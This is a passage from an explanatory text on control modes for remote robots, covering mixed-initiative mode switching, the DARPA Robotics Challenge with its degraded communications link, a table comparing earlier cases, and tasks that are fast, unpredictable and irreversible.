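The experiment's conditions favoured switching. The two kinds of trouble came in different places, so one partner was always working well, and the operators had practised with both. They also had a working link throughout. In the damaged plant, the scanner could fail during a break in the link, when the operator cannot take over.

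Operators can also be too busy to notice that they should hand over control. Chiou and colleagues therefore proposed a mixed-initiative system, in which either the operator or the software can change the mode. The software would compare the robot's progress towards its goal with the best progress possible, and switch modes if the gap became too large.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin later built such a system and tested it twice. With a simulated robot, it improved driving and performance on the second task, and reduced workload, compared with switching by the operator alone. With a real robot, the results were less clear, and the operator's and the software's control decisions sometimes conflicted. The software also needed to take better account of context. An operator who stops to examine a crack is making no progress towards the next waypoint, so a program that measures only progress could take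 control from her during the most useful part of her job.

This limits when a plant should use automatic mode switching. Automatic switching suits the drive, where an unwanted switch wastes a few seconds, but it is a poor idea while the gripper is on the wheel, because switching modes then can change the force.

### A contest with a bad link

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, which began after the Fukushima accident, was similar to the valve example. At the finals in California in June 2015, each of the 23 teams had an hour for its robot to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or debris and climb stairs. The operators worked out of sight of the course.

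DARPA deliberately degraded the link while the robots were indoors. A slow channel of 9,600 bits per second stayed open in both directions. A fast channel of 300 megabits per second, which carried pictures and scans from the robot, opened for only a second at a time, with gaps of up to 30 seconds.

The narrow channel could carry commands and joint angles, but a 100-kilobyte picture would take 83 seconds to cross it. The fast channel could carry hundreds of such pictures in one burst. An operator who needed a new picture after each of eight moves could therefore spend up to four minutes waiting for pictures before gripping the valve. She would do better to use one good scan to mark the valve and check the planned movement, then let the robot carry it out.

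Three teams completed all eight tasks. The South Korean university KAIST won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds with a humanoid that could kneel and roll on wheels. The robot's shape contributed a good deal to the win, since a kneeling robot can stop and wait for a picture without balancing. The third-place robot moved on tracks, which also kept it stable. Operators could safely leave either robot stopped, which they could not do with a robot standing on two feet.

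The team from the Florida institute IHMC came second with a robot that walked. Matthew Johnson, the lead author of *Coactive Design*, worked on the robot, and its interface let operators see and adjust what it was about to do. The result is encouraging for his approach, but one team's result cannot show how much was due to the interface and how much to the quality of the walking software.

In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Atkeson and colleagues surveyed the teams and concluded that operator errors had been a major problem. They thought better interaction between people and robots would be the most cost-effective way to improve performance. DARPA had degraded the communications link between operators and robots to encourage autonomy, but the teams afterwards asked for better ways to involve the operator.

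The contest results are not enough to determine how much the bad link hurt the teams' performance. No team ran the course with a good link for comparison, several robots fell outdoors, where the link was working normally, and teams had been able to practise every task except the surprise task.

### Earlier cases side by side

| Property | Case | Control mode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Haul trucks in mines | Supervisory control | Thousands in service on mapped private roads |
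| Predictability | Household robot NEO | Traded control of whole chores | A remote employee guides it through chores it has not learned |
| Delay | Robonaut grasping a handrail | Supervisory control | Faster than delayed teleoperation, with a fifth of the peak force |
| Speed | DarkStar aircraft | Take-over from supervisory control | Too late to prevent the crash |
| Contact | Removing a nut at MIT | Teleoperation with force feedback | At least as fast as supervisory control |
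| Contact | Clipping and cutting on pig gallbladders | The robot alone | Eight successes out of eight, on a bench |
| Hazard | Long arm at Fukushima | Supervisory control with rehearsed programs | First insertion in October 2026 |
| Hostile interference | Attack drones in Ukraine | Teleoperation by cable, or traded control | Both reduce the effect of jamming |
| Need for help | Robotaxis in a power cut | Remote assistance | Requests came faster than agents could answer |

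Supervisory control appears most often where people had prepared the place or the program beforehand. Teleoperation is still used where the operator has a good connection and, at MIT, a sense of touch. The only last-moment takeover in the table failed, but we can infer little from it about how often takeovers fail, because successful ones are seldom investigated.

### Fast, unpredictable and irreversible

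The hardest tasks combine three properties. Events move too fast for a supervisor to step in, so the time-budget inequality fails. Events are also too unpredictable for her to set good limits beforehand, and nobody can repair the harm afterwards.

A task with any two of these properties still has a workable method. If mistakes are repairable, a robot can sort unfamiliar boxes at high speed, drop a few and try again. If events are slow, an operator can disarm an unfamiliar bomb by hand and stop to think. If the danger is predictable, an automatic device can act alone. A car's airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second, and this can't be undone. People accept having no veto over it because engineers can crash cars repeatedly to test it and its sensors measure sudden deceleration well.

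When all three properties occur together, it is usually better to change the task than to look for the right control mode. Suppose the pipe in the valve room carries steam under pressure, a crack in it is growing, and an injured worker is lying beside it. Closing the valve might save him, or it might raise the pressure behind the crack and burst the pipe. Reducing the pressure from the control room would slow events down. A reading from upstream could show which way the pressure will move. If a second robot can put a shield between the worker and the pipe, he could survive a burst. Each of these steps would help more than delegating more or less to the robot.

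Sometimes none of them is available in time. The choice then depends on whether the robot or the operator is less likely to make a mistake, which is hard to know in an untested situation. Waiting for the operator also means relying on the communication link.

When a task is optional, people can refuse to start it until they have removed one of the three properties. A surgeon can postpone an operation, and plant operators can leave a pipe uncut. A missile crew cannot wait, because the missile arrives whether or not they are ready, so much of what could help them has to happen beforehand, as the Tornado shootdown showed.
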